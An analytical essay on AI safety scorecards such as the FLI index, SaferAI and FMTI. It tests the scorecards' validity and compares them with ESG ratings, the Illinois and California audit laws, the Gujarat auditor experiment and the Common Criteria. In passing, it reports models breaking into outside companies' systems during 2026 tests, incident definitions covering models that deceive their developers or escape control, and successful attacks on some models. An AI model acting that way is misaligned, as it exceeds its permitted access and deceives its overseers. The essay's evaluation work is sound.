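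The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) explains that FLI therefore sought them mainly in universities instead of industry. The reviewers are volunteers, and the present panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Robert Trager, who advises both governments and industry. FLI calls the result "impartial", though it also says it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. In its full report, FLI more cautiously accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

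Panelists with no financial stake in the companies can still have strong views about them. But excluding everyone with strong views would rule out many people who know the subject, and company employees would have a more obvious conflict of interest. It is more useful to check which results the panel's views could have changed.

Replacing one reviewer in four with someone who graded every company a full letter higher would raise each score by 0.25 and give Anthropic a B-. Dropping existential safety, which covers preparation for advanced AI, would also give Anthropic a B-, with a score of roughly 2.9. FLI's finding that no company earned more than a C+ therefore depends on how strict the panel was and on the decision to grade existential safety.

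A shared worry about catastrophe explains the order of the companies less well, because a uniformly strict panel marks everyone down, and removing the existential safety domain leaves the order of the letter averages unchanged. Views that affect some companies' grades more than others' are a bigger problem. One reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer with more faith in that research would probably give higher grades to the companies that invest in it.

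Military work is another example. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. Yet the reviewers explicitly counted military work against Anthropic alone, criticising its work for the Pentagon and its reported link to a strike on a school. They may have thought its involvement more serious or had more evidence about it. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, so its lead might have been larger if they had applied the criterion evenly.

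## Whether raters agree and whether scores predict conduct

There are two ways to check a score against something outside it. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other scores meant to measure the same property, and predictive validity if it forecasts what it should. A driving test has convergent validity if the people who pass it also impress experienced instructors, and predictive validity if they go on to have fewer accidents.

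Agreement between measures proves less when they share a method. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that the measures being compared should use methods as different as possible, and that a test should agree more with other measures of the same property than with measures of different properties. If an anxiety test matches a vocabulary test as closely as it matches another anxiety test, it is probably measuring something other than anxiety.

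### Five companies with three scores

Only five companies have scores from all three of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). The scores below come from FLI, Stelling and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) confirms Meta's score of 31.

| Company | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI | FMTI, December 2025 |
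|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation expresses how well two orders match. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

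Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. The FLI and SaferAI rankings differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, by one place each, so the squared differences total 2. With five companies, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The FLI and FMTI rankings differ by one place each on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their correlation is also 0.9. The squared differences between the SaferAI and FMTI rankings are 1 for OpenAI, 4 for Google DeepMind and 1 for Meta. They total 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

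These correlations are high, but they are based on only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings have a correlation of 0.9 or more with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 4% of the time. Chance would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Most of the agreement also comes from the two ends of the table. All three raters put Anthropic first and xAI last. Among only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, FLI's correlation with each of the other two raters drops to 0.5, and the correlation between SaferAI and the FMTI becomes −0.5. The scorecards can support the claim that Anthropic has published stronger evidence than xAI, but they give little basis for ranking the three companies in between.

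The result also depends on which edition of the Future of Life Institute's ratings is used. In December 2025, the institute scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10. That edition's scores are closer in time to the other two ratings but agree with them less, at 0.7 for SaferAI and 0.8 for the FMTI. The 0.07-point gap between xAI and Meta was enough to cause the lower agreement.

Comparing only two raters at a time allows more companies to be included. FLI and the FMTI both rate eight companies, with a correlation of 0.79. Two random orders of eight companies would match that well less than 3% of the time, so this is better evidence of real agreement than the 0.9 correlation. SaferAI and the FMTI both rate six companies. The sixth is Amazon, and including it lowers their correlation from 0.7 to 0.54.

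### Where the raters disagree

Raters from different organisations disagree mainly because they are rating different things, and careless scoring is unlikely to explain most of the differences. Two members of the FMTI team separately scored each of the 1,300 pairings of company and criterion. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4%, the highest rate of any edition. Two people awarding points at random, at about the same rate as the team, would have agreed on a little over half.

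SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree mainly about the size of the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, which is close to a tie. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21% (SaferAI's researchers quote that last figure as 20%).

The two raters looked at different evidence. Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 41% for this risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. They also found its commitments to monitor models after release more detailed than Google DeepMind's, which rely on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gave credit for what companies had done. Nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta there comes from risk assessment, where it scored 29% and Meta 1%, and about another quarter from its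 support for safety research. SaferAI's rating counts risk assessment and support for safety research only if a company commits to them in its framework.

Stelling and colleagues reply that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. That is fair in this case, since someone can consistently believe that Meta writes slightly better commitments and that Google DeepMind does much more testing. But if the ratings measure different things, so that disagreement between them is no sign of error, agreement between them is also weaker evidence that either is right.

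IBM's 95 on the FMTI measures openness. It doesn't conflict with FLI's or SaferAI's ratings, because neither rates IBM. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and to let outside parties such as auditors see it. It was also the only one to publish a risk evaluation that others could reproduce.

The FMTI agrees more closely with the safety ratings on its safety criteria. Ten of its 100 criteria cover a model's risks and the measures taken against them. On those ten, Anthropic and OpenAI score seven points each, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. The correlation with SaferAI rises from 0.7 for the whole index to 0.87 for these ten criteria, and the correlation with FLI from 0.9 to 0.97. With five companies, this may be luck, but it is what one would expect if the difference in subject had caused some of the disagreement.

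The sharpest contrast is in DeepSeek's letter grades. FLI gives the company an F, while EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gives a B to all four DeepSeek models it lists. EuroSafeAI rates models rather than companies, and its criteria are respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and the refusal of socially harmful requests. It calls its scores preliminary. A model can do well on all of these criteria even if its developer has no safety framework, outside testers or whistleblower policy. Gaps of this kind lowered DeepSeek's FLI grade.

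The letter grades also mean different things. EuroSafeAI gives a B for any score from 65 to 79, and 15 of the 17 models it rates get one, including two of xAI's three. DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 73. If we rank each company by its best model, EuroSafeAI's order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek tied, then xAI. FLI's order is the same except that it puts DeepSeek last. The two raters therefore agree fairly well about which companies are ahead, and comparing an F from one with a B from the other exaggerates their disagreement.

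### Why some agreement is built in

The ratings are not independent of one another, since FLI borrows from SaferAI for its safety frameworks domain and from AI Lab Watch for its existential safety domain. FLI's reviewers did all the grading themselves. They put Google DeepMind a step above Meta on frameworks, a C to a C-, where SaferAI had Meta a point ahead, so sharing criteria did not force them to the same conclusion. (They may also have been reading later versions of the frameworks.)

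The direct borrowing has little effect on the order of the five companies. Without the safety frameworks and existential safety domains, FLI's letter grades average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI, 2.18 for Google DeepMind, 1.15 for Meta and 0.43 for xAI. The order is the same as before, so the correlations do not change.

The raters also overlap in a less visible but probably more important way, because all of them depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that writes long, clear documents has an advantage with every rater, so the raters' scores could agree even if none of them had detected how carefully the companies manage risk. The figures don't rule this out. FLI's grades are meant to cover safety practices in general, yet they agree exactly as well with an index of transparency as with a rating of safety policies. This is a warning sign under Campbell and Fiske's second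 condition.

To get stronger evidence of convergence, a rater would have to compare the scores with something the companies did not write, such as confidential staff interviews, inspections, or outside testers' attacks on the models.

### What ratings of corporate responsibility show

Investors have had the same problem for longer with agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as pollution, treatment of workers and the independence of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings that six of the main agencies gave to the same set of more than 900 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was lowest on governance, at 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, agree almost perfectly.

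To explain why the ratings differed, Berg and his colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same matter with different indicators, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different matters, such as counting lobbying or leaving it out | 38% |
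| Weights | Agencies disagree about how much each matter should count | 6% |

Weights mattered less here than scope or measurement, although people who argue about a ranking often argue about its weights. The FLI grades seem similar, since most pairs of companies come out in the same order whatever weights a reader prefers. Differences in scope are acceptable as long as readers know about them. Differences in measurement are more worrying, because when two agencies claim to rate the same company's labour practices and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is misleading its customers.

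The study also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company in some categories tended to score it higher in others. FLI could check whether its reviewers do this by comparing grades from reviewers who saw one domain with grades from those who saw more.

The figures of 0.9 for AI raters and 0.54 for ESG agencies don't show that AI raters agree better. The ESG figure comes from hundreds of companies, many of them much alike, while the AI figure comes from five, including a clear leader and a clear laggard. Those five are easier to rank, and even raters who agree only modestly would sometimes reach 0.9 on so few companies.

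### Whether scores forecast anything

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested whether the environmental ratings of KLD, then the best-known American social ratings agency, predicted companies' conduct. KLD recorded "strengths", such as a pollution prevention programme, separately from "concerns", such as large emissions or fines. The researchers compared both with official data on companies' later pollution and breaches of environmental rules.

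Companies with more KLD concerns later polluted slightly more and broke slightly more rules. KLD strengths did not predict either outcome. KLD would have forecast better if it had made better use of the public data it had on past emissions and penalties. For AI scorecards, this suggests that a company's record may be more informative than its programmes and policies, if the rater can get a record that does not depend on what the company chose to disclose.

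The link between AI companies' safety scores and their conduct is still largely an assumption. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make companies substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The two latest FLI editions allow a rough test of this link. FLI describes its current harms domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", so the test is how well the December 2025 grades predicted the July 2026 grades in that domain.

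| Company | Safety frameworks, 2025 | Current harms, 2025 | Current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D+ | C- |

As with KLD, the past record was the better predictor, with earlier harms grades having a rank correlation of 0.86 with later harms grades, compared with 0.62 for frameworks grades. The top three companies account for much of both correlations. Among the other five, the correlation falls to 0.35 for earlier harms grades and −0.58 for frameworks grades. The latter is negative because Alibaba had no framework but did fairly well on later harms, while xAI had a framework but got an F.

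This is weak evidence, partly because it covers only eight companies. Largely the same reviewers gave all the grades, so a reviewer with a low opinion of xAI in December could easily have still held it in July. The domain also mixes safety benchmark results with judgements about privacy and military work, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against the Google and xAI models but not against the Anthropic and OpenAI models. FLI's panel had no part in this outcome, so it can be used to check FLI's ranking, which places Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and xAI. Three of the four models came out after FLI sent its reviewers the evidence on 3 June, so for those three the ranking was a forecast. The ranking matched the results, but a random ranking would have a one in six chance of placing the same two companies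 above the other two.

### What a proper test would need

A convincing test would fix the scores first and collect the outcomes afterwards. It would also need an outcome that someone measures in the same way for every company, without relying on the company to report it, which rules out counts of published incidents. Two other outcomes are more promising:

- how often a company's new models misbehave in tests that outsiders run under the same conditions
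- whether the company does what it promised by the date it promised, such as publishing a system card on the day of release.

The tracker of AI agents that Whitehead described could supply the first of these if its operators maintain it. A researcher could test how well the July 2026 FLI grades predict the results of models released over the following year.

Even if the grades closely matched the test results, that might only be because they reflect which companies release their weights. Open-weight models did worst in that tracker, and all three of the companies in the index that publish the weights of their best models are in its lower half. A fair test would measure whether the grades add anything to simpler predictors, such as whether a model is open-weight, how capable it is, and how the company's previous model did. If last year's test result predicts this year's just as well on its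 own, a customer doesn't need the scorecard to predict test results.

The shortage of companies is the hardest problem to solve. If the true correlation between scores and outcomes were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. FLI rates nine. Counting every model separately gives more data, but models from the same company are not independent cases because they share its staff and methods. Following the same companies for years would help more. For example, if a company's grade for outside testing rises, the researcher can check whether outcomes for its next models improve more than they do at companies whose grades stayed the same.

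Any such study could cover only failures common enough to count. A scorecard might predict which models are easy to jailbreak but not which company will prevent a catastrophe, because preventing jailbreaks and preventing catastrophes may depend on different precautions.

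## Audits and legally required reports as better evidence

Almost everything the raters read comes from the companies they rate. An auditor can examine what companies don't publish, such as staff messages and security plans, and report a conclusion without revealing the details.

### What an auditor can find out

Suppose an AI company called Aspen has a published rule that staff may not use a new model widely until testers have checked it for dangerous abilities. Aspen trains many versions of its models, so it makes 60 decisions under this rule in a year. A reader of Aspen's documents can confirm that the rule exists, and perhaps that Aspen claims to follow it. An auditor can learn more in several ways:

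| What the auditor does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Interviews engineers without their managers | Whether they know the rule, and what they do when a test runs late |
| Compares access logs with the dates of test reports | Whether wide use ever began before the tests were finished |
| Picks some of the 60 decisions at random and reads the files | How often staff followed the rule, including on occasions Aspen would rather not discuss |
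| Repeats a test on a saved copy of the model | Whether Aspen reported the result correctly |

The auditor has to choose the files. If staff broke the rule in six of the 60 cases, a random sample of 20 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of five would have a 42% chance. If Aspen chose the 20 files itself, the sample might easily include none.

The interviews help show whether Aspen has adopted the rule, and the logs and files show whether staff carry it out. Repeating a test comes closest to showing that the rule works, though Aspen could still respond badly to an accurate result. An auditor can also inspect things that scorecards leave out, such as the protection of model weights, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not grade.

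### What the laws require, and when

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on advanced AI, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees as an emerging national standard in practice. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice and the White House accord are voluntary.

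| Law or agreement | Who it covers | What they must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model; send officials risk assessments, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Frameworks and transparency reports |
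| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same developers | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Also a summary of each audit and a redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice, already in use | Companies that sign it | Submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office | Whatever the companies also publish |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No public audit report promised |

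The California and New York laws mainly produce more of the text that scorecards already use, in which developers describe their own conduct. These documents are easier to compare because every large developer has to cover the same topics. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats the Illinois audit as a shift towards independent verification.

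Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit should produce evidence about the developer's conduct. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

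The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state normally gets the redacted copy too.

These reports will be the best public evidence that any of the five arrangements is expected to produce, but they will not rank companies by safety. Each auditor checks a company against that company's own framework. A company that promised to stop training at a precise danger level and once failed to do so would have a deviation to explain, while one that promised to "consider appropriate measures" could hardly fail. A rater would have to read each audit alongside the company's framework. Developers with revenue below the threshold will have no audit, even if their models are just as capable.

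Incident reports will be less useful to raters. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymised totals. The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering cases such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The models that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 injured nobody, so most of those break-ins would probably not have counted.

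### The White House accord

The White House accord could produce audits sooner than Illinois. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.

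The accord itself had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

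An auditor hired on the last day of December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits and creates no legal duties, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. If each company writes its own minimum standards, two clean audits could mean different things, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

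If all five American companies in FLI's index meet the deadline, each would soon get a "yes" in a scorecard row for "has an external auditor". The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, have not signed the accord. They are also the four without safety frameworks, so the accord will add evidence about the companies for which raters already have the most.

Government testers could check companies in every country, as the US Commerce Department's testing centre did when it tested DeepSeek's models, but they may come under political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence have been reporting informally to the White House, and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Such a centre might find it hard to publish an awkward result about a company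 the administration favours.

### How independent the present evaluators are

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies about their ties to each outside evaluator, including money, governance and commercial dependence. The institute also distinguishes between outsiders running new tests on a model and outsiders checking whether the company's own tests were sound. A yes-or-no criterion could easily merge these two jobs.

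Almost no company had arranged an independent check of its own tests. Reviewers found "no formal audit" at Google DeepMind and "no independent audit" at Anthropic, even though FLI credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. Outside testing was more common, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay testers, and other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish.

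A paid tester who wants another contract next year has a reason to be gentle, but payment doesn't show that the tester's results are wrong. A company that pays for three weeks of hard testing may learn more than one that relies on volunteers. FLI's findings can't show how often paid testers test too gently, because the findings rest largely on companies' own answers and the reviewers' reading of them.

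### Audit cards

Readers can judge an audit better if the auditors disclose how they worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this. On each card, auditors describe six features of the audit, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They could publish the card separately or include the same information in a system card.

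The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The last column below compares the features with what Illinois will require in an audit report.

| Feature | What a card discloses | Average score, out of 2 | Illinois audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 | Names of those involved |
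| Scope | What they tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 | Compliance with the section on frameworks |
| Method | How they tested it and interpreted the results | 1.15 | Required |
| Access | Type of access to the model, time, money and computing power | 0.35 | Kinds of information reviewed, but not time or money |
| Process integrity | Who chose the auditors, who paid them, and how | 0.15 | Conflicts of interest, but not the fee |
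| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 | Not required |

The reports were weakest on the information readers need to judge an evaluation's independence. Only three of the 20, all of them developers' own reports, earned any points for process integrity, and the details they gave were mostly about people hired for comparison with the model, not the evaluators. The seven reports from outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, earned none.

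An auditor's access to a model limits what a negative result can prove. An auditor who had two days to test a model with its safety filters on might miss an ability that another would find in a month without them. Seven reports included some information about access, but none gave a full account. None specified what would make its findings obsolete either, such as further training of the model. Obsolete findings will be a problem for yearly audits too, since a company may release several models between reports.

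These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The reports are also nearly two years old or older, and the newest system cards disclose more about some test conditions. But governance rules had done little to fill the gaps in disclosure. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that eight called for disclosure about process integrity and only two about access. One of the two was the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of the Code of Practice.

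Filling in a card takes time that a small auditor might prefer to spend on testing, and a dishonest auditor could lie on it. Still, a false statement about who paid for an audit is easier to disprove than a vague impression of independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and the best evidence on the effects of removing one comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who had to hold relevant degrees and could lose their licence for false reports.

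Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
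- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent technical staff measured the pollution again after a random 20% of readings, without warning (the researchers call these visits back-checks)
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did, according to a summary of the experiment by Duflo and colleagues. So 93% of plants passed, but only 41% complied. Even if every compliant plant passed, at most 44% of the plants that passed were compliant. That is barely higher than the 41% for all plants, so a pass gave the regulator almost no information.

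Price competition probably made this worse. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit.

The new system cut false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully at the plants they had not chosen and that did not pay them. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from the regulator. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

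Under Illinois law, AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system, and can pick someone else the following year. Illinois does forbid a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. But Gujarat's old system also had sensible safeguards on paper, and they did not prevent widespread false reporting.

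Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the two readings, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety case was good enough. Back-checks would work best on facts, such as a test score or the date when staff first got access to a model. With only five or six companies, re-auditing 20% of them would make little sense, but a second team could recheck 20% of the findings at every company.

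Random assignment also needs several qualified auditors who don't already work for the companies. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, thinks specialist firms and the large accounting firms can do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They may be able to check internal controls, but fewer firms will be able to judge whether a test of a model's biological weapons risk was sound.

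The plants had a strong reason to respond to accurate audits, because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity. An Illinois court can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. The White House accord has no fines, so an honest audit under it might reveal a problem without giving the company much reason to fix it.

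The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show whether paying auditors centrally would help without back-checks. Duflo and her colleagues warn in the paper that the results may not apply to other sectors, though in the summary they think it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions elsewhere. For AI, the experiment is strong evidence that the old arrangement can fail badly, but weaker evidence that any particular replacement would succeed.

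### When auditors check only the paperwork

Audits, like safety frameworks, could suffer from decoupling, in which formal documents no longer reflect daily work. A company could prepare minutes, forms and signatures for the auditor while its engineers carried on as before. In an extreme case in Gujarat, the regulator trusted the audits so little that its review of them was mostly a formality, and factory owners went to court to abolish the audits because nobody acted on them.

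Under the Illinois law, an auditor judges whether a developer has "substantially complied" and does not have to repeat any tests. An auditor could therefore confirm that Aspen has a testing rule, a responsible manager and a signed form for each of the 60 decisions, without finding out that staff signed some of the forms after they had started using the model. A developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable when the files describe how to steal a model, but they make the auditor's work harder to check later.

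Checking paperwork still helps, because a missing form can reveal a missing test, and staff who expect an audit may take more care to finish the work before signing. The Illinois law also requires the auditor's report to describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, though the developer may redact parts of the published copy. A rater should treat a report on Aspen that described only policies and forms as evidence that Aspen had adopted its rule, but could conclude from one that described random samples, access logs and private interviews that staff had followed the rule, at least in the cases the auditor examined.

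## How to make a fair comparison, step by step

Even with good audits, a rater can compare unlike things. Governments faced this problem decades ago, when they wanted to buy secure computers but couldn't inspect every product themselves. They developed the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. AI raters can learn from its design and its failures.

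### How the Common Criteria work

A protection profile lists what one type of product, such as a firewall, must do and which threats it must resist. The vendor then writes a security target, which states the claims for its own product and specifies which parts will be examined. An accredited laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how these evaluations fail, reports that more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates.

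Certificates traditionally carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how rigorously the laboratory examined the product, not how much protection the product offers. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Ross Anderson, 2020) explains that EAL1 requires only functional testing, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design.

A buyer can't learn much from the level without reading the profile. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write software that very reliably paints it red and get an EAL4 certificate for it. His real example was Windows 2000, which reached EAL4 against a profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". That certificate offered little assurance to a company that wanted protection from determined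 attackers on the internet. Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, but the quotation comes from the profile itself.

Two products can also share a level even though the laboratories examined different parts of them. The most common rating, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), is EAL4+, which means EAL4 plus at least one requirement from a higher level. Windows Server 2003 and SuSE Linux both had it, but Microsoft's *The importance of Evaluated Configuration* pointed out that the Windows evaluation covered more of the jobs a server does. Microsoft had an interest in this comparison, but buyers could check it against the published security targets. An AI scorecard that gives two companies a "yes" for outside testing likewise doesn't show whether the testers examined the same things.

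The standard itself includes a warning about this. In its 2022 edition, Common Criteria (2022), an evaluation "has meaning only in the context of" the properties and methods involved. (A newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May.)

The United States has since dropped the levels. Under its rule of "exact conformance", every product of one type has to meet the same profile, no more and no less. That makes certificates easier to compare, but a vendor gets no credit for solving the problem in a way the profile doesn't cover. The standard also allows "demonstrable conformance", which lets a vendor offer a different solution if it is at least equivalent. AI raters need something like demonstrable conformance when they compare a company that hosts its model with one that publishes the weights.

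### What critics say of the scheme

Some critics think evaluators look at the wrong things. The security specialist Alan Paller complained in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), "You are testing the paperwork," because levels 1 to 4 required evaluators to examine the development process and documents but not the software. Patel describes more hands-on work in American evaluations from 2019 to 2021. Evaluators set up the real device, sent it deliberately broken security credentials and checked that it rejected them for the right reason. But they tested less where the device made testing difficult, and buyers can't see this from the certificate.

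Vendors also choose and pay the laboratory, and they decide what falls inside the boundary. A former evaluator recalls in Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations* that every vendor he worked with eventually asked for "the minimum changes" needed to pass. Anderson adds that laboratories in some countries are much stricter than in others, and that vendors write protection profiles around things they can easily do. Japanese firms, for example, offer certified fax machines that don't encrypt faxes.

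The most embarrassing case involved a terminal on which shoppers type their card PINs. Its makers advertised that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a criminal could record PINs by cutting a small hole in the casing and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, found that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal but no government body had reviewed the work. They couldn't find out which laboratory it was. The case is therefore a better argument against skipping government review than against the full scheme, which includes it.

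*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined whether higher levels go with better security by matching certified products to a public database of security flaws, leaving out smart cards because the database covers them poorly. The correlation between a product's level and its number of known flaws was −0.02, practically zero. The correlation with the flaws' average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less serious flaws. Known flaws are an imperfect measure, since people look harder for flaws in some products than in others. The researchers also found vendors dismissing newly discovered flaws as outside the evaluated boundary.

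### The method

Someone rating AI companies can borrow the Common Criteria's written requirements, explicit boundary around what is being evaluated, and separate statement of how deeply the evaluators looked. The other steps below deal with problems that the Common Criteria handle badly or that only scorecards have.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the claim | Answering a question nobody needs answered |
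| 2. Choose the unit: company, model or deployed product | Judging a product by its developer's policies |
| 3. Write a scope statement for each practice | Treating practices as equal because they share a name |
| 4. Compare only where scopes match, or state the mismatch | Ranking results that measure different things |
| 5. Accept different means to the same end | Marking a company down for an unusual but effective solution |
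| 6. Record the evidence level | Giving a promise as much credit as a result |
| 7. Keep "unknown", "absent" and "not applicable" apart | Mistaking missing information for bad practice |
| 8. Give every company the same chance to reply, and publish scores before and after | Rewarding the company that talks to the rater most |
| 9. Hold some criteria back | Rewarding companies for preparing only what the rater will check |
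| 10. Report profiles, minimum requirements and ranges before any total | Hiding a serious weakness behind several strengths |
| 11. Disclose the rater's ties | Letting a rater grade its own client without readers knowing |

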